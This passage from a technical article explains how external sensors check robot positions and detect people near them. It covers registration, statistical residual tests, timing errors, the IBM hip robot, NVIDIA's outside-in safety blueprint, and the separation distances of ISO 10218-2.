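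Most of these instruments measure only a few points on the robot, but putting markers on every link can cover a whole arm. *Fiducial Exoskeletons* (2026) describes 3D-printed sleeves that carry these markers. From one image, software can recover the position of the base and all the joint angles, and compare the angles with the motor readings. The designer then adds the known shape of each link around the measured points.

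### Putting both measurements in one frame

A robot reports its position in the coordinates of its own map, while a tracker measures in coordinates centred on the tracker. Registration finds the rotation and shift that convert one set of coordinates to the other.

Nabi Pour and colleagues fixed reflectors to the four corners of each mobile robot and parked it at 35 or more places. At each stop they recorded the position and heading that the robot reported and the four reflector positions that the tracker measured. Because the robot stood still for several seconds, differences between the clocks didn't matter. For each reflector, the tracker should measure

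predicted position = R · (A · d + p) + t

where p is the robot's reported centre, A is its reported orientation and d is the reflector's offset from the centre. R and t are the rotation and shift from the robot's map to the tracker's frame. R and t have three unknowns each and the four offsets have twelve, which makes eighteen. Each stop supplies twelve measured coordinates, so two stops are enough in principle. A computer then adjusts all eighteen numbers to minimise the sum of the squared distances between predicted and measured positions. In their tests the answer settled after about ten stops.

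A single bad record can ruin the fit. In the data for the MiR250, a wheeled robot, a data-handling error put the reflectors far outside the building at one stop. To catch such mistakes, Nabi Pour and colleagues ran a second fit that looks for the transformation most of the data support and ignores outliers. The two fits differed by 36 degrees, but by only 0.04 degrees after the team removed the bad record. They kept every other stop, including those with large errors, because those errors were the robot's own and removing them would have overstated its accuracy. They found no stable transformation for a fifth robot, which tracked its position only by counting wheel turns, because its map kept drifting.

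Any error left in the registration enters every later comparison. At a distance L from the centre of the registration points, it is roughly

position error ≈ shift error + rotation error (in radians) × L

A rotation error of 0.1 degrees in the registration adds 8.7 millimetres of position error at five metres. Spacing the registration points farther apart reduces the rotation error. If two points are half a metre apart and their measurements are off by half a millimetre in opposite directions, the fitted frame tilts by 1 part in 500, which is 8 millimetres at a distance of four metres. If the points are four metres apart, the same measurement errors cause an error of only 1 millimetre at that distance. Averaging more readings during operation won't reduce the registration error, because it is the same each time at any given place.

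The best way to find this error is to measure points that were not used in the fit. *Laser-Tracker-Assisted Camera-to-Robot Calibration for Mobile Robots* (2026) did this by measuring a reference point with a laser tracker, photographing it from 30 robot positions, and calculating how far each camera's line of sight passed from the point. In one scene, all 120 distances were under a centimetre, but a second scene gave worse results. The paper assumed that the robot never tilted, which is reasonable on a flat laboratory floor but less so on a ramp.

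### When is a difference too big?

Once both measurements are in one frame, the check can compute the residual:

r = y − h(x)

Here x is the state that the robot reports, h converts x into the measurement that the instrument should give, and y is the actual measurement. In three dimensions, r has three components. Even when the robot is working correctly, r is never exactly zero, so the check needs a rule for how large r may get.

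The rule depends on the covariance S, a 3 × 3 table of how much the residual normally varies in each direction and how the directions vary together. If the sources of error are independent, their covariances add:

S = S(robot) + S(instrument) + S(registration)

The robot's share varies widely between machines. Tobuschat and colleagues calibrated a large KUKA arm to an average error of 0.10 millimetres when they corrected only its geometry, and 0.027 millimetres when they also modelled bending, temperature and gear errors. Nabi Pour and colleagues parked mobile robots and measured their errors. The median ranged from 8.2 millimetres for a recent KUKA platform to 63.5 millimetres for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which they ran without a lidar map. An older KUKA platform with a similar navigation method had a median of 34.1 millimetres. A designer therefore has to measure S(robot)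 on the actual machine.

With one dimension, the obvious test is to divide the residual by its standard deviation σ and raise an alarm if the result is too far from zero. In three dimensions, if the errors along the axes are independent, the check squares each of these ratios and adds them up:

d² = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + (r₃/σ₃)²

If the errors in different directions are correlated, the check rotates the axes to remove the correlation before scaling. The general formula, d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r, combines the rotation and scaling. When the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, each term is the square of a standard normal variable, and the sum follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Values from this distribution exceed 16.27 only 0.1 percent of the time, so a check with that threshold wrongly flags one healthy reading in 1,000.

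Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 millimetres across the camera's line of sight and 2 millimetres along it. A 3-millimetre residual across the line of sight gives d² = 36 and triggers an alarm, while the same residual along it gives d² = 2.25 and does not. A single distance limit for both directions would be either too strict along the line of sight or too loose across it.

A 0.1 percent error rate is much too high for a check that runs 100 times a second:

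100 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 360 false alarms per hour

The usual remedy is to require several exceedances in a row. If the errors are independent in time, the probability of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 360,000 readings per hour, that happens about once every 2,800 hours, or 116 days. Waiting for the third reading after the first adds a delay of 20 milliseconds.

However, successive errors are seldom independent. A half-hidden marker gives a similar error for as long as something covers it, and smoothing filters spread one bad reading over several. If each error lasts for a tenth of a second, or ten readings, there are 36,000 separate errors an hour. One in 1,000 of these exceeds the threshold for all ten readings, so the check will give 36 false alarms an hour despite the three-in-a-row rule.

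Large errors can also be more common than the normal distribution predicts. When Hao and colleagues tracked without obstructions, about one frame in 60 (1.7 percent) was off by more than 5 centimetres. If the errors had been normally distributed with the same spread along each axis, it would have been about one in 7,000. The chi-square threshold is therefore only a starting point, and the designer should set the final value from many hours of recorded healthy operation.

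### Slow drift

Testing readings individually is a poor way to find small, lasting errors. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre along each axis and the arm's base has shifted by 1 millimetre, only about one reading in 200 exceeds the threshold. With the three-in-a-row rule, an alarm then takes about 20 hours on average.

A cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to monitor product quality, finds the shift much sooner by adding up small deviations in the same direction. After each reading it updates a running total:

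g(new) = max(0, g(old) + r/σ − 0.5)

On a healthy robot, r/σ averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 at each reading keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, r/σ averages 1 and the total grows by about 0.5 per reading. With an alarm threshold of 20, the test detects the shift in about 40 readings, or 0.4 seconds at 100 hertz. If errors are independent, it gives a false alarm roughly once a year of continuous running. Covering both directions along three axes takes six totals, which shortens the time between false alarms to about two months.

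This test also adds up registration error, so a constant error of 1 millimetre would cause a false alarm in the same 0.4 seconds. The designer can subtract a number larger than 0.5, but the test will then miss slow drifts below that size. The smallest drift that the check can find therefore depends largely on the quality of the registration.

### Clock errors and false speeds

Position comparisons on a moving robot also depend on time. If the camera's timestamps are off by 20 milliseconds and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the check compares two places 20 millimetres apart:

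1 m/s × 0.020 s = 0.020 m

With a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, this gives d² = 400, which raises a clear alarm even though the robot is healthy. The false error points along the direction of travel, reverses when the robot reverses, and disappears when it stops.

Nabi Pour and colleagues saw this pattern with the older KUKA platform. Its apparent error along the path stayed at 200 to 300 millimetres on each straight section and changed sign at the corners. The robot's top speed was 0.47 metres per second, so the clocks must have been about half a second apart. Its average error across the path, which a clock offset barely affects, was 17.6 millimetres. They had already tried to align the clocks by matching the speed profiles from the robot and the tracker, but the robot logged its position only about six times a second. The newer platform logged 50 times a second and drove more slowly,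 and its error along the path was 7.5 millimetres.

Matching motions can also hide a constant delay in the robot's reports. If the reports are always 50 milliseconds old, the alignment will remove the delay and the residual will look normal, just as registration against the robot's own positions hides a constant position error. Measuring the offset directly is better, for example with a light on the robot that the controller switches on at a recorded time and the cameras can detect. Any remaining timing uncertainty should go into S as an extra error along the direction of travel, equal to speed times that uncertainty. This prevents false alarms at high speed but makes the check less sensitive to a robot that is ahead of or behind its reported position.

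Speed is harder to check than position because cameras and trackers usually obtain it by subtracting successive positions. If each position has an error of σ and the readings are Δt apart, the error in speed along one axis is

σ(speed) = √2 · σ / Δt

With σ = 1 millimetre and Δt = 10 milliseconds, the velocity error along each axis has a standard deviation of 141 millimetres per second. A stationary arm will appear to move at about 225 millimetres per second on average, because speed is never negative and so the errors along the three axes don't average out to zero. Robots are commonly limited to 250 millimetres per second while someone programs them at close range, and this check would show a stationary arm exceeding that limit in more than a third of readings.

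Comparing positions 100 milliseconds apart reduces the error to 14 millimetres per second, and fitting a straight line through all eleven readings in that interval reduces it to about 10. But the result is the average speed over the interval, so it is effectively 50 milliseconds old. If the arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the measured speed will be 0.1 metres per second too low. The designer has to allow for this lag when calculating how far the robot must stay from people.

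### The hip robot's camera check

IBM's hip-implant robot combined most of these steps around 1990. A patent by Glassman and colleagues, granted in 1995, describes the design in detail. The robot was a factory arm with an extra joint, and a plate next to its cutter carried eight infrared lights. Three image sensors in a rigid frame tracked the lights to about 0.1 millimetres, and a camera processor computed the position and orientation of the plate.

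The cutter itself carried no lights, so a separate safety processor calculated its position from a chain of three transformations:

T(cutter to robot) = T(camera to robot) · T(plate to camera) · T(cutter to plate)

The cameras measured the middle transformation continuously. The other two came from a registration before surgery. The controller moved the arm to several positions and sent the safety processor its computed cutter position at each one. The processor then fitted the transformations by least squares. The preferred way to find the offset between the cutter and the plate was to hold the cutter's tip at a fixed post, which the robot located by touch, and turn the plate to many orientations around it.

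The safety processor then tested the cutter's position against a model of the permitted volume. The model consisted of simple solids for the upper and lower parts of the implant and the cutter's path to the bone. Each solid had flat or curved surfaces with simple equations, so the processor could check whether a point was inside by putting its coordinates into them. It combined the results using a tree of logical operations such as "inside this solid or that one". The boundary lay about a millimetre beyond the furthest planned position of the cutter's centre. The controller could send one volume for each phase of the operation, or a tighter one for each cut.

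If the cutter was outside the volume, the safety processor signalled the controller to freeze the arm, using a dedicated, electrically isolated line. Glassman and colleagues found that the check detected a boundary crossing to within about 0.2 millimetres when the cutter kept its orientation, and 0.4 when it turned. The check ran only three or four times a second, and at normal cutting speeds the cutter travelled about 2 millimetres in total before it stopped. That was acceptable for slow milling, but a factory arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel 250 to 330 millimetres between checks.

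The cameras could check the cutter's position only relative to the robot, but the surgeon needed it to be correct relative to the bone. A clamp therefore fixed the bone to the robot's base, and strain gauges between the bone and clamp detected slips of about 0.1 millimetres. Before cutting, the robot touched three metal pins in the bone to find their positions, and the system matched these to a scan of the patient's leg.

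This was a strong check against a runaway arm or an encoder that failed during surgery, but it shared two inputs with the controller: the cutter positions used for registration and the permitted volume. A constant error in the cutter positions would have done limited harm, since the robot located the bone in the same coordinates and the error would largely have cancelled out. An error in the permitted volume would have been more serious, because if the controller sent the wrong volume and cut to match it, the cameras would not have detected the error. The freeze signal also worked only if the controller responded to it. As a backup, the safety processor could cut power to the arm, and a timer did so if the controller failed to confirm every 16 milliseconds that it was working.

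Comparetti, De Momi and colleagues, in *Optically tracked multi-robot system for keyhole neurosurgery*, used a similar check on a chain of three robots that positions a probe for brain surgery. Ten times a second, the system checks whether the optical tracker agrees with the robots' encoders and whether all the markers are visible. If either check fails, the system stops the probe and enters a safe state.

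Their design also uses the tracker to steer the robot. When Comparetti and colleagues deliberately introduced errors of up to 100 millimetres into the largest robot's registration, the system still brought the probe to within about 0.06 millimetres of its target, because it kept measuring and correcting the remaining error. But they measured this accuracy with the same tracker, so the result wouldn't reveal a constant error in the tracker. A tracker that guides the robot is part of the onboard controller, so only the comparison with the encoders still provides a separate check.

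## Detecting people near the robot

An external check on a robot's arm can compare its own measurement with the position the robot reports. It has no such report for people near the robot unless they wear radio tags, so it has to detect them using light, sound, radio waves or weight. Each of these methods misses some people.

Sensors also differ in what happens when they break. A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts, and it signals "clear" only while every beam arrives, so a dead lamp stops the robot just as a person would. A camera with a neural network, by contrast, signals only when the network finds someone, so a crashed network gives the same output as an empty room. Much of the extra engineering in camera systems goes into distinguishing those two cases.

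### What each sensor detects and misses

The figures below are typical of products on sale, and individual models vary. The ratings are the performance levels from a to e.

| Sensor | What it can detect | Range | Response time | Usual best rating | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | A finger (14 mm) or hand (30 mm) | 10 to 20 m between posts | 10 to 30 ms | e | Reaching around it, or already being past it |
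| Safety laser scanner | A leg (50 to 70 mm) | 3 to 9 m | 60 to 120 ms | d | An arm above the scan plane, obstacles, thick dust |
| Pressure mat | A person's weight, from about 35 kg | Its own surface | 20 to 200 ms | d | Stepping over it or leaning in from the side |
| 3D time-of-flight camera | An arm or a body | 2 to 10 m | 100 to 300 ms | c or d | Glare, very dark or shiny surfaces, obstacles |
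| Radar | A whole person | 5 to 9 m | About 100 ms | d | A person standing still, reflections from metal |
| Ultrasonic array | A hand or a body | 0.2 to 3 m | 50 to 200 ms | Often none, at most d | Soft clothing, slanted surfaces, air jets |
| Worn radio tag | The tag, to within 10 to 50 cm | Tens of metres | 50 to 500 ms | Usually none | An untagged visitor, a flat battery |
| Camera with a neural network | A person who is large enough in the image | 5 to 30 m | 100 to 500 ms | Usually none | Obstacles, glare, unusual postures or viewpoints |

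A light curtain detects people only as they cross the plane between its posts. It cannot detect someone who has already walked through, so the robot must not restart just because the beams are clear again. The usual remedy is a restart button outside the cell, positioned so that the person pressing it can see the whole area.

A safety laser scanner scans a single flat plane, often at shin height. Denenberg (2019), in *3D sensors*, points out that the scanner therefore has to stop the robot when it detects legs a few metres away, because the person's arms could be much closer. Designers usually allow about a metre for this reach. Denenberg co-founded Veo Robotics, which was developing a rival 3D camera system, but the geometry is right. The plane can also pass above a foot. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes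 a system for mobile robots that addresses this problem by projecting a laser line on the floor about 50 centimetres from the robot and using a camera to look for breaks in it. In laboratory light, the system detected a shoe, ignored a box's shadow, and missed very thin objects such as cable ties in under 5 percent of trials.

Pressure mats work in darkness and smoke, and they keep detecting a person who stands still. But they cover only the floor, so they miss a worker who stands off the mat and leans over its edge to put a hand beside the robot.

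A 3D time-of-flight camera measures distance at many points by timing reflected light, so it can detect a raised arm that a scanner misses. Small, cheap versions are much less precise. *Estimating Scene Flow in Robot Surroundings with Distributed Miniaturized Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) reports noise of 8 to 11 percent of the distance for one such sensor. At two metres, that is 16 to 22 centimetres, which is precise enough to locate a torso but not a hand.

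Radar works through dust and darkness, but many radars detect people by their movement and can miss those who stay still. *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (2026) tested a low-cost radar on three people who were sitting or lying nearly still in a home. Two standard methods, which look for reflections stronger than their surroundings, had average detection rates between 51 and 79 percent. A new method reached 92 to 95 percent, which would still be far too low for a safety function on its own. Radar can also detect breathing. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rule-Based, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning in Human Estimation* (2025), breathing makes a person's reflection vary 0.2 to 0.5 times a second, while furniture gives a constant signal. A breath takes two to five seconds, so this check is too slow to stop an arm that is about to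 hit someone, but fast enough to prevent a restart while someone is still in the cell.

Ultrasonic arrays measure distance by timing the echoes of sound pulses. They can detect clear glass, which light-based sensors often miss. An echo from two metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return, so if eight sensors fire in turn to keep their echoes separate, a full round takes nearly a tenth of a second. Thick clothing absorbs some of the sound, and a slanted surface can reflect it away from the receiver.

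A worn tag can reveal a person behind a stack of pallets if its signal gets through, but it can't reveal a visitor who has no tag. High-visibility vests have a similar limitation in orchards. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that a lidar detected the vests' reflective strips well at distances up to four metres, but failed when something covered the strips. Some people in an orchard may also not wear a vest. The paper proposes adding a detector that looks for people in general, so that anyone detected only by the second system must be missing a vest. A factory could identify untagged visitors in the same way by comparing tag readings with detections from a laser scanner.

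Ordinary cameras cover a large area cheaply, and a neural network can distinguish a person from a pallet, but objects block their view. If a camera hangs 5 metres above the floor and a 2-metre stack of pallets stands 6 metres away, the line of sight over the stack drops half a metre for every horizontal metre. The stack will therefore hide a worker crouching to a height of 1 metre anywhere within 2 metres behind it. Adding cameras helps, but it takes many. *OmniRobotHome* (2026) calculated how many cameras a room needs for at least two to have a clear view of each joint in a person's body. With nothing in the way, fewer than 10 were enough for nearly all joints, but a furnished room needed 19 to reach 95 percent of joints.

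Even people in plain view can go undetected. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf detector, YOLOv8m-Pose, on footage of pedestrians from raised cameras. The detector found 43 percent of the people in one scene and 26 percent in another. On six frames from a third camera, pointed almost straight down, it found 9 percent. The detector dates from 2023 and the footage shows streets, so a current system trained on footage from its own warehouse should do much better. But ceiling cameras have similar views, so a buyer should ask for detection rates measured from the planned camera positions.

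When a detector misses a person, it gives no warning. Lerch (2026) proposes a second monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. A mismatch suggests the detector may have missed someone. This could catch failures even when the image is sharp enough to pass a simple quality test.

### Why occupancy is easier to certify than tracking

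Occupancy sensing detects whether anyone is inside a marked area, while tracking estimates where each person is and usually how fast they are moving. A robot with occupancy sensing has to slow down or stop whenever someone enters the zone. With tracking, it can adjust its speed to each person's distance and keep working with people closer by.

An occupancy sensor is easier to certify because its output is yes or no, which a tester can check directly. The tester puts a standard object, such as a dark cylinder the width of a leg, in the places in the zone where detection is hardest and confirms that the sensor detects it every time. The sensor can treat anything that differs from the empty scene as a person, so most of its mistakes are false stops.

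Detecting whether someone is present doesn't require memory of earlier frames. *PepDeTech* (2026) describes a small time-of-flight sensor for counting people in offices. Its first stage compares each frame with a fixed background, so its output depends only on that frame. Later stages follow people from frame to frame, so their output also depends on earlier frames. A tester can't try every possible sequence of frames, but the tracker still has to work correctly when two workers cross paths or one stops behind a pillar for a minute.

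*PepDeTech* confirms an object as a person only if it overlaps with detected motion, which rules out a chair that someone has moved. This makes sense for counting office workers, but it would be better for a robot to stop for the chair than to risk ignoring a person who is standing still.

Speed is also difficult to estimate. The miniature sensors in *Estimating Scene Flow* take 15 readings a second, so a mannequin approaching at 0.15 metres per second moves only a centimetre between readings. Noise hides this movement, so the software has to compare readings several steps apart, which adds delay. A tracker therefore needs proven limits on its position error, speed error and delay, while an occupancy sensor needs only a proven detection size and response time.

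Using a neural network also makes occupancy monitoring harder to certify. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a network that estimates, from 3D points, how much of each of two zones is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1 percent of the inner zone is occupied, and slows to 70 percent of its normal speed if only the outer zone exceeds that threshold. The monitor was triggered repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded materials. But in a zone of two cubic metres, 0.1 percent is two litres, several times the volume of a hand. The paper presents the monitor as a research prototype and leaves certification to later work.

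### NVIDIA's outside-in blueprint

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* uses the term "inside-out safety" for sensing on the robot and "outside-in safety" for sensing from cameras and other equipment in the building. NVIDIA's example of inside-out safety is Agility's humanoid robot Digit. Outside-in sensors can cover the area behind a load that blocks the robot's own view.

The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced its Halos safety system for robots in June. It includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, reference software that connects building cameras to a robot's safety controls. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe release 1.3 of the blueprint as early access and warn that some features are unfit for production use.

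The first component, camera perception, uses neural networks to find and track people and vehicles in the video. The software then reports their movements, mostly as simple events. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* lists three kinds: someone enters or leaves a marked zone, crosses a virtual line called a tripwire, or comes too close to a machine.

A second component, the Safety AI Monitor, checks whether each camera still delivers a usable picture. During installation, it learns the camera's normal range of brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. It then analyses the same video as the perception software and marks the camera invalid if the picture stays outside that range for long enough. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* lists causes such as a covered lens, fog, lost focus and a broken video stream. At start-up, the monitor treats every camera as invalid until it has received a run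 of healthy frames. However, it measures picture quality, not the detector's accuracy, so a camera stays valid even if the network misses a crouching worker in a clear image.

The event integrator combines reports that seem to describe the same situation. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)*, it matches events across cameras and time, puts the most severe first and passes on the monitor's assessment of each camera. It also discards events that arrive too late and, according to NVIDIA, forwards only those that reach a high confidence threshold. This should reduce false stops, but an installer needs to test that an event still gets through when only one camera has a view of the person.

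The decision maker turns the combined events into commands. It is a small program with a fixed set of states and rules, which makes it much easier to verify than the neural networks. It can run on the main processor or on a separate section of NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer that has its own power and clock. In one sample application, still a preview, it commands a Digit robot to slow down when a person is within two metres and to stop when a person is within one. Those distances are fixed, but the distance a robot needs depends on its speed and the system's delays.

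The last component is the log, or "black box". NVIDIA's *Safety Black Box (SBB)* describes a central file where every component records errors and safety events. The log helps engineers reconstruct an incident, but it would be weaker evidence in a dispute because it is an ordinary file on a computer that the site controls.

These parts are less separate than they appear in the list. In the configuration that NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* measured, perception and the safety software shared one computer, including its processor, graphics chip and video decoder. NVIDIA also recommends the same camera model and settings everywhere, which makes the pictures easier to combine but raises the risk of common-cause failures.

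Some faults can also be mistaken for an empty room. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the program that receives events silently drops messages it can't read, so a mismatch between software versions shows up only as missing events. An optional 3D mode, which merges several cameras into one overhead view, has a related problem because merged events don't record which cameras contributed. The decision maker therefore continues to accept them after the monitor has marked one of those cameras invalid.

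### The trailer-loading case

NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers at a warehouse dock. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. The blueprint uses cameras at the dock to decide when it can mute (temporarily suspend) the forklift's onboard safety function.

NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* states that the software mutes the function only if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in the restricted zone around the gate. If any of these conditions fails, the software restores the function.

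The restricted zone check directly detects whether anyone is in the zone. The count of people in the trailer is less reliable because it depends on every earlier crossing of the tripwire. The software adds one when someone goes in and subtracts one when someone comes out. If two workers walk in side by side and the software counts them as one, the count returns to zero when the first comes out, and the forklift can drive with its safety function muted while the second is still inside. With a camera covering the whole interior, and the interior set up as another restricted zone, the system would no longer depend on the count.

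The example is also limited to a single forklift, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, because the system may not reliably match a command to the right forklift when two are in the same area.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, has inspected what NVIDIA calls a "safety concept" for this trailer-loading example, meaning a design for how the system will keep people safe. This is a useful early step, but it doesn't certify the finished software or any particular warehouse. As of NVIDIA's June announcement, TÜV Rheinland was still conducting a separate inspection of the IGX Thor computer, the Halos software and the link to the sensors for certification readiness.

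NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab that helps customers prepare for certification. ANAB, the US accreditation board, lists the lab as a "second party" body in its *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025), so the lab's inspections aren't independent third-party inspections. Customers still have to take its certificate to an outside firm such as TÜV Rheinland for final certification.

NVIDIA claims in *Robot Safety* that the outside-in approach helps manufacturers reduce safety incidents and false stops and increase throughput. The throughput claim is plausible, since a forklift that stops for trailer walls wastes a lot of time. The claim about incidents depends on how often the cameras miss a worker, and NVIDIA gives no detection rate or incident count to support it.

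### When the cameras let the robot go faster

A camera system that can only trigger additional stops adds a layer of protection, but one that mutes another sensor must detect people in its place. For example, a forklift's onboard scanner might fail to stop the vehicle for 1 in 10,000 people who step into its path, while the cameras miss 1 in 100.

cameras add stops: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

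cameras mute the scanner: 1 in 100

The first line assumes that the two systems' misses are independent. The second applies to people who step in front of the forklift while the scanner is muted. Compared with the scanner alone, the same cameras make the forklift 100 times safer in the first arrangement and 100 times more dangerous in the second.

For this reason, ISO 13849-1 allows muting only if other means keep people safe in the meantime, and it requires the muting system to be reliable enough not to weaken the original protection. If the forklift's scanner has to meet performance level d, the cameras that switch it off need a safety rating too.

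*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a camera to plan protective zones, not to stop the robot. The camera records where people stand and work over several shifts, and software then proposes new zones. A safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone uses it. The camera sends nothing to the robot or its safety circuit, so a factory can add it to an existing cell. If it misses a person, the existing safety sensors still stop the robot. Repeated misses could still do harm by making a busy area look empty, so the engineer's review has to catch this error.

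Muting also makes it urgent to notice when the camera system itself fails. NVIDIA supplies a sample receiver program that stands in for the forklift's controller. By default it raises a fault after ten missed signals from the decision maker, counting the first after 5 seconds and each of the others after another 5.5:

5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 seconds

If the connection broke while the scanner was muted, the receiver could take almost a minute to raise the alarm. Even its strictest setting takes 5 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 8 metres. An integrator would need a much faster timeout in the forklift itself that restores the scanner if permission to mute stops arriving.

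## Setting the separation distance from delay and error

By the time a robot reacts to a person, that person has moved from where the sensor detected them. The protective separation distance allows for this. It is the smallest robot-to-person distance at which the robot can still stop in time, and a monitor has to trigger the stop as soon as the measured distance falls below it. ISO 10218-2 builds it from six lengths:

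Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition also requires the integrator to state the response time of each safety function in the instruction handbook, along with stopping distances for applications that rely on separation. The integrator therefore has to know the delays in the whole system, and no supplier of a single component can provide that total.

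### The six terms

Sh is the distance the person covers before the robot stands still. If tr is the reaction time, which ends when the robot begins to slow, and ts is the braking time, then

Sh = vh × (tr + ts)

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, vh, designers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. For separation distances below half a metre they assume 2.0, because a hand can move faster than a walking body. People can exceed both speeds. Someone hurrying at 2.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres more in half a second than someone walking at 1.6.

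Sr is the robot's travel at full speed during the reaction time, vr × tr. Ss is its braking distance, which is vr² / 2a for a steady deceleration a. Harder braking shortens Ss, and it often shortens the person's travel, Sh, by more, because the person keeps walking while the robot slows. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), an arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. Sh came to 0.85 metres, 0.69 of it during braking.

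C, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain it is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the smallest object the curtain detects, so C is 128 millimetres for a curtain that detects a 30-millimetre hand. For a scanner at shin height, C is usually about a metre, to allow for reach.

Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Zr is easy to underestimate. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible, typically 0.1 millimetres, which is about the repeatability of a good arm. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, compared the tool positions given by their own model of an arm and by the manufacturer's model, and found average differences of 7 to 11 millimetres. Both positions were calculated, so Zr should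 still come from an outside measurement of the arm.

Take a shin-height scanner, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. With 10 centimetres of uncertainty for the person and 1 for the robot, the sum in metres is

Sp = 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 2.31

Halving the robot's speed would save 38 centimetres. Halving the reaction time would save 39, and the robot could keep its speed.

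### Where the delay comes from

Until the arm begins to slow, both the person and the robot are moving at full speed, so every extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time costs

(1.6 + 1.0) m/s × 0.1 s = 0.26 m

An extra 100 milliseconds of braking costs slightly less, 21 centimetres, because the robot averages half its speed while it slows.

The 0.3 seconds in the example might break down as follows for a camera taking 30 pictures a second:

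| Stage | What happens | Delay | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera takes its next picture | 40 ms | 10 cm |
| Processing | Software finds the person and calculates the distance | 100 ms | 26 cm |
| Network | The stop request travels to the safety controller | 40 ms | 10 cm |
| Safety logic | The safety controller reads the request and switches its output | 40 ms | 10 cm |
| Brake onset | The drives respond and the arm begins to slow | 80 ms | 21 cm |

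The exposure stage includes the wait for the next picture, since a person may step into view just after the last one. Dim light can lengthen this stage if the camera compensates with a longer exposure.

The delay budget has to use the longest credible value at each stage. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows why, using a humanoid behind a light curtain. The safety controller took 15 to 40 milliseconds per cycle, the wireless link 30 to 39 with an upper limit of 192, and the robot's receiver 5 to 20. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Excluding the light curtain's own delay, the total ranges from 0.35 to 1.25 seconds. A person can walk 2 metres in 1.25 seconds, and the robot's workspace measured only 3 metres by 1.5.

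Stopping was the longest stage and among the least certain. The team could measure the robot's reception and stopping times but not certify them, because both depend on parts inside the humanoid that have no safety certification. A humanoid that takes one second to stop would need more than the fixed one-metre stopping distance in NVIDIA's sample application for Digit, because the person alone would travel 1.6 metres in that time.

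Very short delays also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. The resulting separation is only 0.236 metres, before adding C and the uncertainty in the person's position. But the example allows 5 centimetres for braking, and an arm that slows steadily from 5 metres per second to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres. Correcting this raises the separation to 0.44 metres. The 4 milliseconds also cover only two cycles of the robot's control loop, so the sensor's delay would have to be added.

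### NIST's testbed

NIST tested an early version of the formula on a real robot in August and September 2011, while ISO was still drafting its specification. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a seven-axis arm hanging from an overhead rail. Two laser scanners faced each other across the work area, about 5 metres apart and 40 centimetres above the floor. The arm worked above that height, so the software could treat anything that moved in the scanning plane as a person.

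The software detected changes from a recorded background, so a person who stood still did not gradually blend into the scene. But if someone moved a fixed object, then until staff recorded a new background, the software could miss a person who entered the space where the object had been.

The robot reported its own position over the network. Another computer calculated its speed from successive reports and represented the arm as four circles around the tool, forearm, elbow and base. The monitor stopped the robot if any circle came too close to a person. To register the scanners, staff had the robot hold a tube in three places and, on a screen, lined up the scanned tube with the robot's reported positions. The scanners therefore provided an external check on the person's position but not on the robot's.

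For the tests, Szabo and colleagues added a separate system as a reference. Its six infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the robot's gripper and on a mannequin, which staff pushed toward the moving robot on a wheeled platform. Szabo and colleagues checked the reference system against the robot's own position data, which they considered accurate to about 2 millimetres at the speed used, and found a largest error of 5.3 centimetres.

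Their formula groups the terms differently:

S = K(H) × (T(R) + T(B)) + K(R) × T(R) + B + C

K(H) and K(R) are the speeds of the person and the robot, T(R) is the reaction time, T(B) is the braking time and B is the braking distance. C covers the size of each party and the uncertainty in its position, with 0.9 metres for the person and 0.25 for the robot. For a person at 2.0 metres per second, a robot at 0.5, a reaction time of 0.41 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the report calculates

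S = 2.0 × (0.41 + 0.10) + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.025 + 0.9 = 2.15 m

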